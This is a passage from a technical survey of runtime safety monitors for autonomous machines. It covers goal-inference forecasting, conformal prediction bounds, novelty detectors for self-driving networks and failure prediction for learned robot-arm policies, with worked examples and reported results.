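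After ten such steps, the probability of B would be about two in a billion. If the robot then switched its goal to B, it would have to take ten steps towards B before the monitor's estimate gave both goals the same probability. To prevent this, the monitor mixes its belief after every step with an even distribution over all goals, weighted at 0.3. The probability of B is then at least 0.15 before each step, and a single step towards B raises it to at least 0.57.

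The monitor predicts positions by sampling goals from its belief and simulating the robot's next moves. In one example, it correctly predicted a right turn while the robot was still driving straight.

Yoon and Sankaranarayanan tested the monitor on simulated robots and on 277 recordings of people walking between five goals in a room of 8.4 by 18.8 metres. They predicted positions 5, 10 and 15 steps ahead. At ten steps, the forecast gave the true cell a probability of at least 1% nearly 70% of the time. This is a lenient test of accuracy, because up to a hundred cells can meet that threshold at once. Accuracy fell with longer horizons and more possible goals.

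Sankaranarayanan concludes in the slides that inferring goals allows longer and more accurate forecasts than extrapolation. The slides also list two drawbacks: a simplified model of the robot's motion and a restricted language for describing goals. A further drawback, which matters for safety, is that the method assumes the robot moves sensibly towards a goal on the list. A robot whose learned controller is failing may not be heading for any goal.

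### Where the numbers come from

In the runway example, engineers could estimate the initial probability from traffic records, the recogniser's error rates from labelled images, and the collision risks from simulations. All of these can change after the engineers measure them.

Suppose fog makes the recogniser detect only half of all moving vehicles, instead of the 90% it detects in clear weather. After a first report of "not moving", the true risk is 0.048, but a monitor that still uses the clear-weather rate computes 0.018. The monitor therefore underestimates the danger in fog, when the pilot's own view is worst.

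Engineers can refit a model as conditions change. For the drone geofence monitor, Yoon and colleagues compared a simple physical model with recorded flight data and fitted a probability distribution to the differences, which came from wind, satellite positioning and the model's simplifications. Fitting the distribution to almost 2,000 data points took less than 0.1 seconds, so a drone could update its model in flight when the wind or its load changes, but they kept the model fixed in their tests.

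Refitting does not help if the list of states omits something that matters. Suppose one waiting vehicle in ten has permission to cross the runway. Those with permission set off with a probability of 0.4 per step and the others with 0.02. A model that has only the state "waiting" learns the average:

0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.058

For a vehicle with permission, the estimate of 0.058 is too low by a factor of about seven. More data would only narrow the interval around this estimate, because the interval's width reflects the number of observations and does not show whether a variable is missing.

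Skurka and colleagues tested this by withholding some variables from the learner, so the convergence theorem no longer applied. Most interval monitors remained cautious but became less accurate. In snakes and ladders, the exception mentioned earlier, the interval monitor underestimated some risks and at some thresholds missed more violations than the ideal monitor. It still did better than the regression.

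A common missing variable is one that causes a sensor to repeat its errors. In the runway calculation, two "moving" reports raised the risk to 0.44 because the model treats their errors as independent. If glare on the lens caused both reports, the second adds almost no information. Engineers can include the sensor's condition in the hidden state, as Junges and colleagues do in one version of their airport model. But including two possible sensor conditions doubles the number of states, and the one model that Skurka and colleagues could not learn within 12 hours was of this kind.

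Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, propose monitoring the assumptions. Their example is an underwater vehicle that uses sonar to follow a pipeline. Murky water can make the sonar less reliable than modelled, and a strong current can change how the vehicle responds to commands. A separate monitor for each assumption would estimate the probability that it still holds, and a logical formula would combine these estimates. For example, if the vehicle has detected an obstacle, the formula ignores the assumption that the vehicle never overlooks one.

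This proposal has no test results. Low confidence would not necessarily mean that an accident is near, because a vehicle can be safe even when its model is wrong. Engineers could also monitor only the assumptions they had thought of.

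## Training a fast predictor and bounding its errors

In *neural predictive monitoring*, engineers train a neural network to imitate a slow, exact checker, then deploy only the network on the system. They bound its errors with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses held-out examples.

### Doing the slow work in advance

To monitor the corridor car in this way, engineers would sample thousands of states, and a program would label each one by whether the car comes too close to a wall in the next few seconds. One simulation per state is enough if the state determines everything that follows. If the car could behave in several ways from the same state, a reachability program has to cover them all.

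In *Conformal Quantitative Predictive Monitoring of STL Requirements for Stochastic Processes*, Cairoli, Paoletti and Bortolussi (2022) studied systems with random motion, including an automatic anaesthesia pump and a building's heating. They simulated 50 runs from every training state and 500 from every test state. Generating the data took about 20 hours for the largest models, and training took between 30 minutes and 6 hours. Each prediction then took microseconds on a graphics processor.

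The network is most accurate where its training examples are dense, so the choice of states matters. Cairoli and colleagues mention sampling states evenly from a region or in proportion to how often the system visits them. Sampling evenly produces many states that the car never reaches, but sampling from ordinary driving produces few that lead to a crash.

### Requirements as formulas

The labelling program needs a precise requirement. *Signal temporal logic* is a language for requirements on quantities that change over time. "Always stay more than r metres from the obstacle for the next H seconds" becomes

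G[0, H] ( d(t) > r )

where G means "always" and d(t) is the distance to the obstacle t seconds from now. The formula has a *robustness* value, which is positive if a run satisfies it and negative if the run violates it:

ρ = smallest value of d(t) − r for t between 0 and H

The robustness is the smallest safety margin over the horizon. If r is 2 metres and the distances at the next five steps are 6.0, 4.5, 3.2, 3.9 and 5.1 metres, the robustness is 3.2 − 2 = 1.2 metres. The car would still satisfy the requirement if every distance were a metre shorter.

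Longer formulas also have a single robustness value. "A and B" takes the smaller of the two values, "A or B" takes the larger, and "not A" reverses the sign. "Eventually" takes the largest value over the interval, because a robot that has to reach its charging station within a minute only has to be there at one moment in that minute.

Some requirements depend on what has already happened. *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future* (Ulus, 2026) proposes rules that pair a condition with a requirement, such as "if a pedestrian has stepped onto the crossing, stay behind the line for the next three seconds". A monitor checks the condition against the recorded history and the requirement against each predicted future. Planning software can generate thousands of possible futures, each up to 30 seconds long, so these checks have to be fast.

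Other requirements can't naturally be measured in metres. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, an engineer supplies reference images, for example of a gripper that is not holding an object. The formula uses the distance between the embeddings of the current image and the reference images. In one example, this distance rises from 0.327 to 0.427 over four frames as the gripper closes on the object. It passes the threshold of 0.409 at the last frame, which violates the requirement "always not holding".

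### From 99 errors to a bound

*Split conformal prediction* turns a network's past errors into a bound on its next one:

1. Divide the labelled examples into a training set and a calibration set, and train the network only on the training set.
2. For each of the K calibration examples, compute the error, meaning the predicted margin minus the true margin. A positive error means that the network made the situation look safer than it was.
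3. Choose an error level δ, sort the errors, and take the p-th smallest, where p is (K + 1) × (1 − δ), rounded up. Call this error C.
4. During operation, subtract C from every predicted margin and warn if the result is negative.

In an invented example, there are 99 calibration errors and the error level is 10%, so p = 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest error is 2.2 metres and the network predicts a margin of 3.0 metres, the lower bound is 3.0 − 2.2 = 0.8 metres and the monitor does not warn. At an error level of 5%, p is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 3.4 metres, the same prediction gives a lower bound of −0.4 metres and the monitor warns.

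The method works because, if the new situation comes from the same source as the calibration situations, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when sorted with the 99 calibration errors. In 90 of those places, it is no larger than C, the 90th smallest calibration error. There is therefore at least a 90% probability that the true margin is at least the predicted margin minus C.

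This argument assumes that the examples are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order is equally likely. It doesn't assume that the network is accurate or that its errors follow a bell curve. An inaccurate network has a large C, so its monitor warns nearly all the time.

The number of calibration examples limits how low the error level can be set. With 99 examples and a level of 1%, C is the largest error in the set. At 0.5%, C would have to be the 100th smallest of 99 errors, so there is no finite bound and the monitor always has to warn. A level of 0.1% requires at least 999 examples.

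Engineers can also choose which error to calibrate. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) describes two options for a monitor that predicts the system's future path. One bounds the error in the robustness of the whole formula and is more accurate. The other bounds the parts of the formula separately, so an engineer can see which part of the requirement is at risk.

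### Wider bounds for harder situations

Subtracting the same C everywhere makes the same allowance for error for a slow car in an empty corridor as for a fast one at a corner. The 2022 monitor by Cairoli and colleagues instead predicts a range for the margin, from its 5th to its 95th percentile. Calibration then widens or narrows every range by the same amount, but the ranges can still differ in width between situations. The monitor labels a situation "safe" if the whole range is above zero, "unsafe" if the whole range is below zero, and "risky" if the range includes zero.

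For one requirement on the anaesthesia pump, this monitor classified 83% of states correctly and 2.5% wrongly. It labelled the remaining 14.5% risky, although they were clearly safe or clearly unsafe. Its ranges were 2.7 times as wide as those that contained 90% of the simulated outcomes. Across all the systems, its ranges were on average 34% wider than the simulated ones, and fewer than 5% of its predictions were wrong.

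Yes-or-no monitors can use conformal prediction to reject doubtful predictions. For each of the two possible answers, the monitor computes how unusual the situation would be, compared with the calibration examples, if that answer were correct. A prediction is trustworthy if one answer fits the examples well and the other fits badly. If both fit well, or neither does, the network may be wrong.

*Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability* tests this with two designs on six simulated systems with noisy and mostly incomplete measurements. One design predicts directly from the measurements, while the other first reconstructs the system's full state and then classifies it. In both, a small additional classifier learns which predictions to reject.

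| Simulated system | Measured | Direct: accuracy / rejected | Two-step: accuracy / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum on a cart | Energy | 96.3% / 27.3% | 98.4% / 10.0% |
| Three water tanks | All levels | 98.9% / 7.5% | 98.9% / 10.5% |
| Helicopter, 28 variables | Altitude | 99.6% / 8.5% | 99.8% / 4.0% |

The two-step design was usually better because it also learned from the true states in the training data. For the helicopter, it made 16 errors in 10,000 test cases and rejected all 16, along with about 390 correct predictions. For the pendulum, it classified 91 dangerous cases as safe, and the rejection rule flagged 81 of them. A prediction took less than a microsecond, but deciding whether to reject it took 0.3 to 2 milliseconds. The monitor also needs a way to handle rejected predictions, such as running a slower check or giving a warning.

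### Changing the requirement after training

A monitor trained to predict the robustness of one formula is of little use when the requirement changes. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) presents monitors that can check many requirements after a single round of training. They use images to estimate whether a machine has met its requirements over the last few moments, rather than to predict whether it will meet them. This estimation is difficult because an image does not directly give distances or speeds.

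One of their networks estimates seven quantities, such as the clearance ahead. For each quantity, it outputs the smallest and largest values in each of five time windows, which makes 70 numbers. The robustness of any "and/or" combination of these is calculated by taking minimums and maximums, which never enlarges an error. If all 70 numbers are within their error bounds, every such combination is too, so one calibration covers them all.

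A simpler network outputs only the seven current values, and the monitor stores them over time. In a simulated pedestrian crossing, this gave a tighter bound for the shortest window, with a C of 0.21 compared with 0.33. For a window of 16 steps, it gave a looser bound, with a C of 2.25 compared with 0.56, because the bound had to cover the worst error across all the stored values.

The researchers also tested both monitors on traffic that Waymo recorded, which they redrew as small overhead images. They used 50,000 8.8-second scenes for training, 1,066 for calibration and 567 for testing. With an error level of 10%, the bounds held in more than 90% of cases for every requirement. For a lane-change rule that requires space in front and on both sides, the 70-number monitor certified 77% of time steps as safe and made no false certifications.

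### Missed dangers within a 90% guarantee

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage on average over randomly drawn situations and calibration sets. With 99 calibration examples and an error level of 10%, the true coverage of a given monitor typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points.

More seriously, the guarantee allows the bound to fail in 10% of all situations, without limiting the share of dangerous situations that the monitor misses. If only 4% of situations are dangerous, a monitor could miss all of them and still satisfy the guarantee.

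For one of the Waymo requirements, the 70-number monitor certified 85% of time steps as safe, and 98.5% of these certifications were correct. But traffic violated the requirement in only 4% of time steps, so the few wrong certifications covered 32% of all the unsafe time steps.

Cairoli and colleagues describe *label-conditional* conformal prediction, a variant that calibrates each kind of example separately. If engineers compute C only from dangerous examples, the monitor misses at most 10% of dangerous situations on average. This requires at least nine dangerous examples, and lowering the limit to 1% requires at least 99. A machine that rarely fails produces few such examples, so engineers may have to rely on simulated failures, which may not resemble real ones.

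### Situations that are harder than average

Suppose 80% of a car's driving is on open road, where the bound holds 97.5% of the time, and 20% is at junctions, where it holds only 60% of the time. The average is

0.8 × 97.5% + 0.2 × 60% = 90%

so the monitor satisfies its guarantee even though it is unreliable at junctions. Engineers can calibrate junctions separately, but the same problem can then arise among different kinds of junction. No finite calibration set can cover every situation separately.

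*Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2025) calibrates its predictions separately for each possible manoeuvre. In the main example, a car approaches a crossroads where it can go straight, turn left, or make a forbidden right turn into a one-way street. A single range for the margin would have to cover the safe manoeuvres and the forbidden one, so the car's planner couldn't use it to choose between them.

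The GenQPM method generates many possible paths from the current state using a diffusion model, a type of network that turns random noise into realistic examples. A classifier sorts the paths by manoeuvre, and each manoeuvre gets its own range and C. The target coverage was 90% for every manoeuvre. Training the diffusion model took about three minutes. If the requirement changes, engineers have to repeat the calibration but not the training.

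| Simulated case | Width of single range | Combined width of separate ranges | Coverage by manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal with three resting levels | 23.2 | 10.8 | 90–91% |
| Crossroads, no right turn | 15.4 | 7.4 | 95–99.7% |
| Crossroads, distance from another car | 10.0 | 11.9 | 87–94% |
| Crossroads, both rules and a pedestrian | 15.0 | 8.5 | 93–97% |
| Room with obstacles, two routes rare | 1.1 | Infinite | 86–90% |

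Separate ranges were much narrower when the manoeuvres led to clearly different margins. They did not help with the distance from another car, where every manoeuvre was safe. In the last case, the system rarely took two of the four routes, so there were too few examples of them and some ranges became infinitely wide. Coverage of 86% or 87% is below the target, but small calibration groups can produce shortfalls of this size.

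### Whole journeys

A monitor that makes ten predictions a second makes 100 during a ten-second drive. If each prediction's bound may fail with a probability of 10%, at least one bound could fail in almost every drive without violating the guarantee. The simplest correction is to divide the allowed failure probability by the number of predictions. To keep the probability of any failure during the drive to at most 10%, each bound may fail with a probability of at most 0.1%, which requires at least 999 calibration drives.

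Hoxha and colleagues use a less wasteful method. They take the largest error in each calibration scene and choose C from these, so that the bound holds throughout a new scene with a probability of at least 90%. For the clearance ahead in the Waymo scenes, over the shortest window, this raised C from 0.81 to 5.96 and reduced the share of time steps that the monitor could certify as safe from 98% to 71%. For the requirement where the monitor had wrongly certified 32% of unsafe time steps, the stricter bound removed all the wrong certifications but reduced the certified share from 85% to 52%. Monitors for robot policies often use a threshold that varies during the task instead of a fixed C.

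Successive moments of a journey are also not exchangeable, because each state depends on the one before. The weaker guarantee by Hoxha and colleagues therefore uses only one random moment from each calibration scene. When Cairoli and colleagues used their 2022 monitor on successive states of a single run, the mathematical guarantee no longer applied, and the monitor's ranges tended to be slightly too narrow or too wide. The practical effect was small in these simulations, and coverage on sequential data stayed close to the 95% target in the experiments with partial observation.

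### When the monitor changes the system

Calibration runs usually record what happens when nobody intervenes. If a warning makes a car brake, the car may stop in the middle of a junction with traffic behind it, and few, if any, of the calibration runs may include that situation. The fallback, not the original controller, then affects what happens next. A bound for whole journeys still holds until the first intervention, because the journey up to that point is the same as it would have been without a monitor. Engineers need calibration runs with the fallback active to cover what happens afterwards. If they then change the alarm threshold, the car will brake in different places, and those runs may no longer be representative.

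Improving the network can also break the guarantee. *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability* expanded both the training set and the calibration set with examples that the monitor had rejected. The average rejection rate fell from 11% to 8% for the direct design and from 9% to 6% for the two-step design. But the new calibration set contained more difficult cases than the system normally meets, so it was no longer exchangeable with the test cases, which the guarantee requires. Measured coverage still rose above the 95% target, because the network had become more accurate on the cases it used to get wrong.

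### Allowing for distribution shift

Exchangeability also fails if engineers calibrate a monitor in a simulator and then use it on a real machine. *Robust conformal prediction* allows for this by assuming a limit ε on the distribution shift. One measure of the shift is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between any event's probability in calibration and its probability in use. It ranges from 0 for identical conditions to 1 for conditions with nothing in common.

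If ε is 0.05, an event with a probability of 5% in calibration can have a probability of up to 10% in use, so engineers have to calibrate at about 5% to keep the error level in use at 10%. For the 99 illustrative errors, Zhao and colleagues' formula then selects the 95th smallest instead of the 90th. C rises from 2.2 to 3.4 metres, so the monitor now warns when the predicted margin is 3.0 metres. If ε is 0.10, no number of calibration examples gives a finite bound at the 10% level, because the shift alone could account for all the permitted errors.

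Engineers have to choose ε, but they can't work out the right value from the calibration data, because that value depends on conditions the data do not include. Trial runs in the new conditions can help them estimate it, but with enough trial runs they could calibrate on those directly. In *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) apply the method to simulated drone swarms, in which the shift can come from a drone that deliberately ignores the common control strategy. They note that the size of the shift is often not known exactly beforehand, and treat ε as a setting that makes the monitor more cautious.

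The bound also depends on whether engineers measure the shift in full sequences of readings or in prediction errors. In an example with a simulated F-16, Zhao and colleagues add random noise to the aircraft's altitude, with a standard deviation of 3 feet in calibration and 3.5 feet in use. The total variation distance is about 0.07 for a single altitude reading but about 0.7 for a sequence of 100, because many small differences together make the two conditions easy to tell apart. At an error level of 10%, a limit of 0.7 would rule out any finite bound. The shift in the prediction errors is never larger than the shift in the full sequences and may be much smaller, so a limit on the shift in the errors can still give a useful bound.

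## Detecting unfamiliar inputs in learned driving systems

Some monitors look for distribution shift directly, by comparing the current camera image with the driving network's training images. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) notes that learned models tend to perform well on data like their training data but not on data far outside it. An unfamiliar scene can therefore be a warning that the network may soon make a mistake. Engineers can build such a monitor without examples of crashes, because it only has to learn what normal driving looks like. *ReAP* (2026) describes monitors for robot arms that use the same idea.

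### SelfOracle

An early monitor of this kind for cars was SelfOracle, which Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe. It watches networks that learned to steer from camera images by imitating a human driver. It works as follows:

1. Engineers train an *autoencoder* on images from normal driving. This is a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from that code. It usually rebuilds familiar kinds of image better than unfamiliar ones.
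2. For each normal image, a program computes the *reconstruction error*, the average squared difference between the original pixel values x and the rebuilt values x′:

   e = (1/N) × Σ (x − x′)²

   where N is the number of pixel values.
3. The program fits a *gamma distribution* to these errors. This is a curve for positive quantities with a long tail of large values, and two numbers, the shape α and the rate β, determine it.
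4. Engineers choose the false-alarm rate they will accept in normal driving. The program sets the alarm threshold so that only this share of the fitted curve lies above it.
5. While the car drives, the monitor averages the errors of the last few images and warns if the average exceeds the threshold. Averaging keeps a single odd image from causing an alarm.

For one autoencoder, the fit gave α = 15 and β = 392. The average normal error was therefore 15/392 ≈ 0.038. Accepting false alarms 5% of the time puts the threshold at about 0.056, and accepting them 1% of the time puts it at about 0.065. (A conformal threshold would not require the errors to follow a gamma curve.)

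Stocco and Calzana tested SelfOracle in Udacity's driving simulator. Three driving networks each drove on three tracks in eight conditions, for a total of 72 simulations of two laps each. One condition matched the training data. The others added a day-night cycle, rain, snow or fog, or combined the cycle with one kind of weather. A failure meant the car left the road or hit something. A warning counted as correct only if it came in a window of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before the failure.

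| Accepted false-alarm rate | Failures predicted | False alarms in normal conditions | False alarms in altered conditions | Share of warnings that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 28% |
| 1% | 56% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 32% |

The paper's introduction reports the 77% alongside a false-alarm rate of 1%, but no setting in its detailed results achieved both. At the 5% setting, the measured false-alarm rate in normal conditions was close to 5%, so the gamma curve fitted well there. DeepRoad, an older method that compares each image with a sample of training images, predicted only 33% of failures at the same setting.

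Stocco and Calzana also report that SelfOracle could predict failures up to six seconds ahead, but they advise caution. The simulator made conditions worse gradually, so the images were already unusual long before the car left the road. On a real road, though, low sun can blind a camera within a second as a car rounds a bend.

*DeepGuard* (2021) later used an autoencoder's reconstruction error to prevent collisions with other vehicles at the roadside. Much of the other work since has looked for better signals than reconstruction error.

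### Signals from the driving network

SelfOracle needs the training images but no access to the driving network. It cannot distinguish a well-trained network from a badly trained one, because both receive the same images. Several other signals depend on how the driving network responds to an image.

One way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to measure disagreement within an *ensemble*, a group of networks with the same design and training data but different random starting values. Each network outputs a steering angle, and the spread of the angles measures uncertainty. If five networks output angles between 4 and 5 degrees to the left, the scene is probably familiar. If the angles range from 10 degrees left to 8 degrees right, at least some of them must be wrong. Engineers need the training data and the design to build an ensemble, but they don't have to alter the original network.

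*Monte Carlo dropout* obtains a similar spread from one network by running it many times on the same image, each time with a different random set of units switched off. ThirdEye, a monitor from the same group as SelfOracle, uses *attention maps*, which show how strongly each part of an image influenced the steering angle. Both methods require access to the network's internals, and computing the attention maps takes a long time.

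*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared these signals on 265 failures in the Udacity simulator. Some failures happened in extreme conditions such as snow at night, some in milder weather, and the rest in sunshine with driving networks that the researchers had deliberately trained badly. The table shows the share of failures that each monitor predicted, averaged over one, two and three seconds before the failure.

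| Signal | Extreme conditions | Milder weather | Faulty network in sunshine | Share of warnings that were correct | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error (SelfOracle) | 95% | 84% | 57% | 60% | 12.8 ms |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 100% | 89% | 92% | 78% | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 100% | 90% | 93% | 96% | 17.7 ms |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 96% | 83% | 95% | 37% | 13.6 ms |
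| Attention maps (ThirdEye) | 94% | 75% | 95% | 24% | About 100 times as long as an ensemble |

In extreme conditions, SelfOracle did better in this test than in its original one, probably because warnings here could come much closer to the failure. The ensembles were the most accurate overall, but they also became less reliable when predicting further ahead. In milder weather, the ensemble of 50 predicted every failure one or two seconds ahead and 70% of them three seconds ahead.

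In the tests with faulty networks, Grewal and colleagues trained new, sound networks for the ensembles and for dropout, then ran them on images recorded while the faulty networks were driving. The experiment therefore shows that sound networks become uncertain about the scenes into which a faulty network steers the car, but not that a faulty network's own uncertainty would reveal the fault.

A less computationally demanding method is to change the image slightly and compare the network's outputs. *MarMot* (Ayerdi, Iriarte et al., 2023) runs the driving network on the camera image and on its mirror image. If the network steers 10 degrees left on the original, it should steer 10 degrees right on the mirror image. If it steers only 4 degrees right, the 6-degree difference is the uncertainty score. Other versions darken or blur the image, which should leave the steering angle almost unchanged.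 The monitor only has to run the existing network a second time, without access to its internals or any additional networks.

Ayerdi and colleagues tested this on a small physical rover that follows a track marked with coloured tape. The disturbances included artificial fog, a torch shone at the camera and a covered line. The best versions of the monitor detected all the faulty networks and up to 65% of the disturbances that drove the rover off the track. In the Udacity simulator, they detected up to 54% of disturbances and 88% of faults. These results were better than or similar to those of an ensemble, dropout and SelfOracle.

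*Neuron-activation patterns* can also signal an unfamiliar input. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019) describes a monitor that stores which of a network's units are on or off for each training image. During operation, the monitor rejects the network's decision if the current pattern is not among those stored. This method requires access to both the training images and the network's internals.

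Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, measured how well a related signal, the novelty of a network's internal values, predicts errors. They used LaneSegNet, a network that draws a map of the nearby lanes from camera images, and defined a failure as an average lane error of more than half a metre. They rated each monitor by the probability that it gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen success, which is 0.5 for guessing. This probability was between 0.64 and 0.73 for novelty. It was 0.78 for a classifier trained on the same kind of internal values, with past failures as examples, and 0.83 for another classifier that used only the map LaneSegNet had drawn.

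The pattern was similar for VAD, a network that plans a car's path. A classifier using VAD's internal values scored 0.87, and one using the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path scored 0.92. Adding the internal values to the visible information did not clearly improve the scores for either network. These tests used recorded drives, so they measured errors in maps and plans rather than crashes. The results still weaken the case for demanding access to a supplier's network, at least for these two networks and the internal values tested.

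### Unfamiliar scenes and unsafe scenes

All the novelty signals rest on the assumption that unfamiliar scenes are dangerous and familiar ones are safe. In the SelfOracle results, strange scenes were often harmless. At the 5% setting, the monitor gave false alarms in 11.9% of harmless windows in altered conditions, more than twice the rate in normal conditions. Ayerdi and colleagues also recorded 70 runs, each about one lap long, in which the rover stayed on the track despite milder disturbances.

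The reconstruction error is a poor guide to danger because it gives every pixel the same weight. Take the autoencoder with an average normal error of 0.038 and a threshold of 0.065, and suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1. An unusual sky that fills half the image and comes out wrong by 0.25 adds

0.5 × 0.25² ≈ 0.031

to the error, which becomes 0.069 and causes an alarm. A person lying on the road might fill 1% of the image. Even if the squared error there rises by 0.5, the total rises by only 0.005, to 0.043, and the monitor gives no warning.

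Cars can also crash in familiar scenes. When faulty networks drove in sunshine, SelfOracle predicted 82% of failures one second ahead but only 41% three seconds ahead. This is probably because the images looked normal until the car had drifted towards the edge of the road. A person needs roughly three seconds to take over at 30 miles per hour, so many of these warnings would have come too late.

Even a definite recognition error may be harmless. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) gives the example of a car that mistakes a horse-drawn carriage ahead for a truck. The mistake does no harm if the car keeps a safe distance, but it could if the car approached quickly and its planner predicted that the carriage would keep moving at a truck's speed. A monitor that examines only the image, or only the recogniser, cannot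 distinguish these two situations.

*Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) describes a monitor for networks that predict where other road users will go. The monitor calculates how much a wrong prediction worsens the car's planned path and reports only the harmful errors.

### Forecasting the safety margin

Sharifi and colleagues forecast the safety margin of the whole machine instead of measuring how unfamiliar its input is. Their main example is an aircraft that taxis along a runway. A network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, and a simple controller steers towards the centreline. The aircraft must stay within 5 metres of that line, so its margin is

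φ = 5 − |distance from the centreline|

The forecaster is a neural network with three kinds of input: the recent safety margins, the recent outputs of the camera network, and fixed conditions such as cloud cover and the time of day. It doesn't need the camera network's internals or training data, so a company that buys the camera network from a supplier can still use it. For each of the next few seconds, it predicts a range of possible margins with their probabilities. The monitor can then warn when the median forecast reaches zero, or it can replace the median with a pessimistic forecast that the true margin should fall below only 0.5% of the time.

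In the carriage example, such a monitor would give no warning as long as the predicted gap remained large. It would warn if the gap was closing too quickly, regardless of how the recogniser classified the object.

Sharifi and colleagues trained forecasters on 1,996 simulated taxi runs lasting about 200 seconds each. They also used 175 short episodes of a car keeping its lane in the Udacity simulator. The table shows results for the best of four forecasters, the Temporal Fusion Transformer, with a three-second horizon.

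| Requirement | Median forecast: violations predicted / warnings correct | Pessimistic forecast: violations predicted / warnings correct |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft within 5 m of the centreline | 98.5% / 99.3% | Over 99.9% / 92.4% |
| Aircraft heading within 5° of the centreline | 61.8% / 80.4% | 93.2% / 30.8% |
| Car within 5 m of the centreline | 62.7% / 88.0% | 98.5% / 60.5% |

The pessimistic forecast caught most of the violations that the median forecast missed. But for the aircraft's heading, more than two-thirds of its warnings were false, partly because heading violations were much rarer in the data than distance violations.

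The result for the aircraft's distance probably makes the method look better than it is. In many runs, the camera network's errors caused the aircraft to keep following a line more than 5 metres to one side of the centreline. The scoring counts every three-second period that contains a violation, apparently including periods that begin when the aircraft is already too far out. It is much easier to predict that a violation will continue than that a new one will start.

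A forecast took about 2 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor. Extending the horizon to 12 seconds made the distance forecasts less accurate. Engineers could collect more training runs on cloudy afternoons, when the monitor was less accurate than in other conditions.

The study compared the four forecasters with each other, not with SelfOracle or an ensemble, so it does not show how much better forecasting the safety margin works than detecting unfamiliar images. Unlike a novelty detector, the method needs a machine that can measure its safety margin while it runs, for example by satellite positioning, and training data that contains many violations. The forecaster receives no images, so it can't react to a strange object ahead until that object affects the camera network's output or the machine's motion.

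Forecasts can also help engineers find failures before deployment. In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Naziri and Stocco (2025) forecast a simulated car's future states to identify near misses, then vary the conditions around each one. Their method exposed 38% more failures than a leading failure predictor and took less time.

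## Predicting the failure of learned robot policies

A robot arm that puts dishes into a cabinet has no simple safety margin like an aircraft's distance from the centreline. It can move smoothly, stay clear of every obstacle and still fail because the gripper closed beside the plate. Monitors for such robots therefore learn to recognise success or failure from recorded runs.

### Vision-language-action models

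Many recent robot policies are *vision-language-action models*. Developers build them by taking a network that already relates images to text and training it further on recorded robot demonstrations. The policy receives camera images, the robot's current position and an instruction such as "pick up the cup", and it outputs movements, typically as seven numbers for the gripper's position, orientation and opening.

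OpenVLA returns one movement at a time. π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, plans a *chunk* of movements. In the tests in *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026), π0 planned 50 movements, and the robot carried out the first five before the policy received new images and planned again.

*SAFE* (2025) reports that these models have success rates as high as 80–90% on tasks they were trained on, but 30–60% on new ones. Ma and colleagues found that policies also differ in how they fail. π0 often repeated an unsuccessful grasp, a variant called π0-FAST swung the arm about, and OpenVLA tended to stop moving.

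Equations of motion are little help in predicting such failures. Suppose a gripper squeezes a 0.4-kilogram mug between two fingers with a force of 5 newtons. The mug stays in place if friction can carry its weight:

2 × μ × 5 ≥ 0.4 × 9.8 ≈ 3.9 newtons

where μ is the coefficient of friction. A dry mug with μ = 0.5 holds, because the left side is 5. A wet one with μ = 0.3 slips, because it is 3. The formula is simple, but a camera measures neither the friction nor the weight, and it may not show exactly where the fingers touch.

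The arm's path may not reveal the failure either. In two simulated examples in *SAFE*, the policy missed the object and went on to the placing movement with an empty gripper. The arm moved much as it would in a successful run, so extrapolating its motion would give no warning.

### Unfamiliar images combined with uncertain actions

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes FIPER, a monitor that needs no examples of failure. Since unfamiliar scenes are often harmless, FIPER warns only if the images look unfamiliar and the policy's choice of action also seems uncertain.

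FIPER measures novelty by feeding the policy's compressed version of the images into two small networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second is trained on successful runs to reproduce the first network's outputs. FIPER uses the distance between the two outputs as the novelty score, because it is small for familiar images and larger for unfamiliar ones.

To measure uncertainty, FIPER runs the policy many times on the same images. This works for policies that generate movements partly from random noise, because each run gives a different chunk. The variance of the results would be misleading, because it can be higher when the policy has two clear options than when it has no clear plan. If five of ten samples pass an obstacle 10 centimetres to the left and five pass it 10 centimetres to the right, the variance is 100 square centimetres. If the samples are instead spread evenly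 from 9 centimetres left to 9 centimetres right, the variance is only 33 square centimetres.

FIPER therefore sorts the samples into bins and computes the *entropy*

E = −Σ p × ln p

where p is the share of samples in each bin. The two clear options give ln 2 ≈ 0.7, and ten samples in ten different bins give ln 10 ≈ 2.3. The monitor adds up each score over the last few moments and warns when both sums exceed their thresholds.

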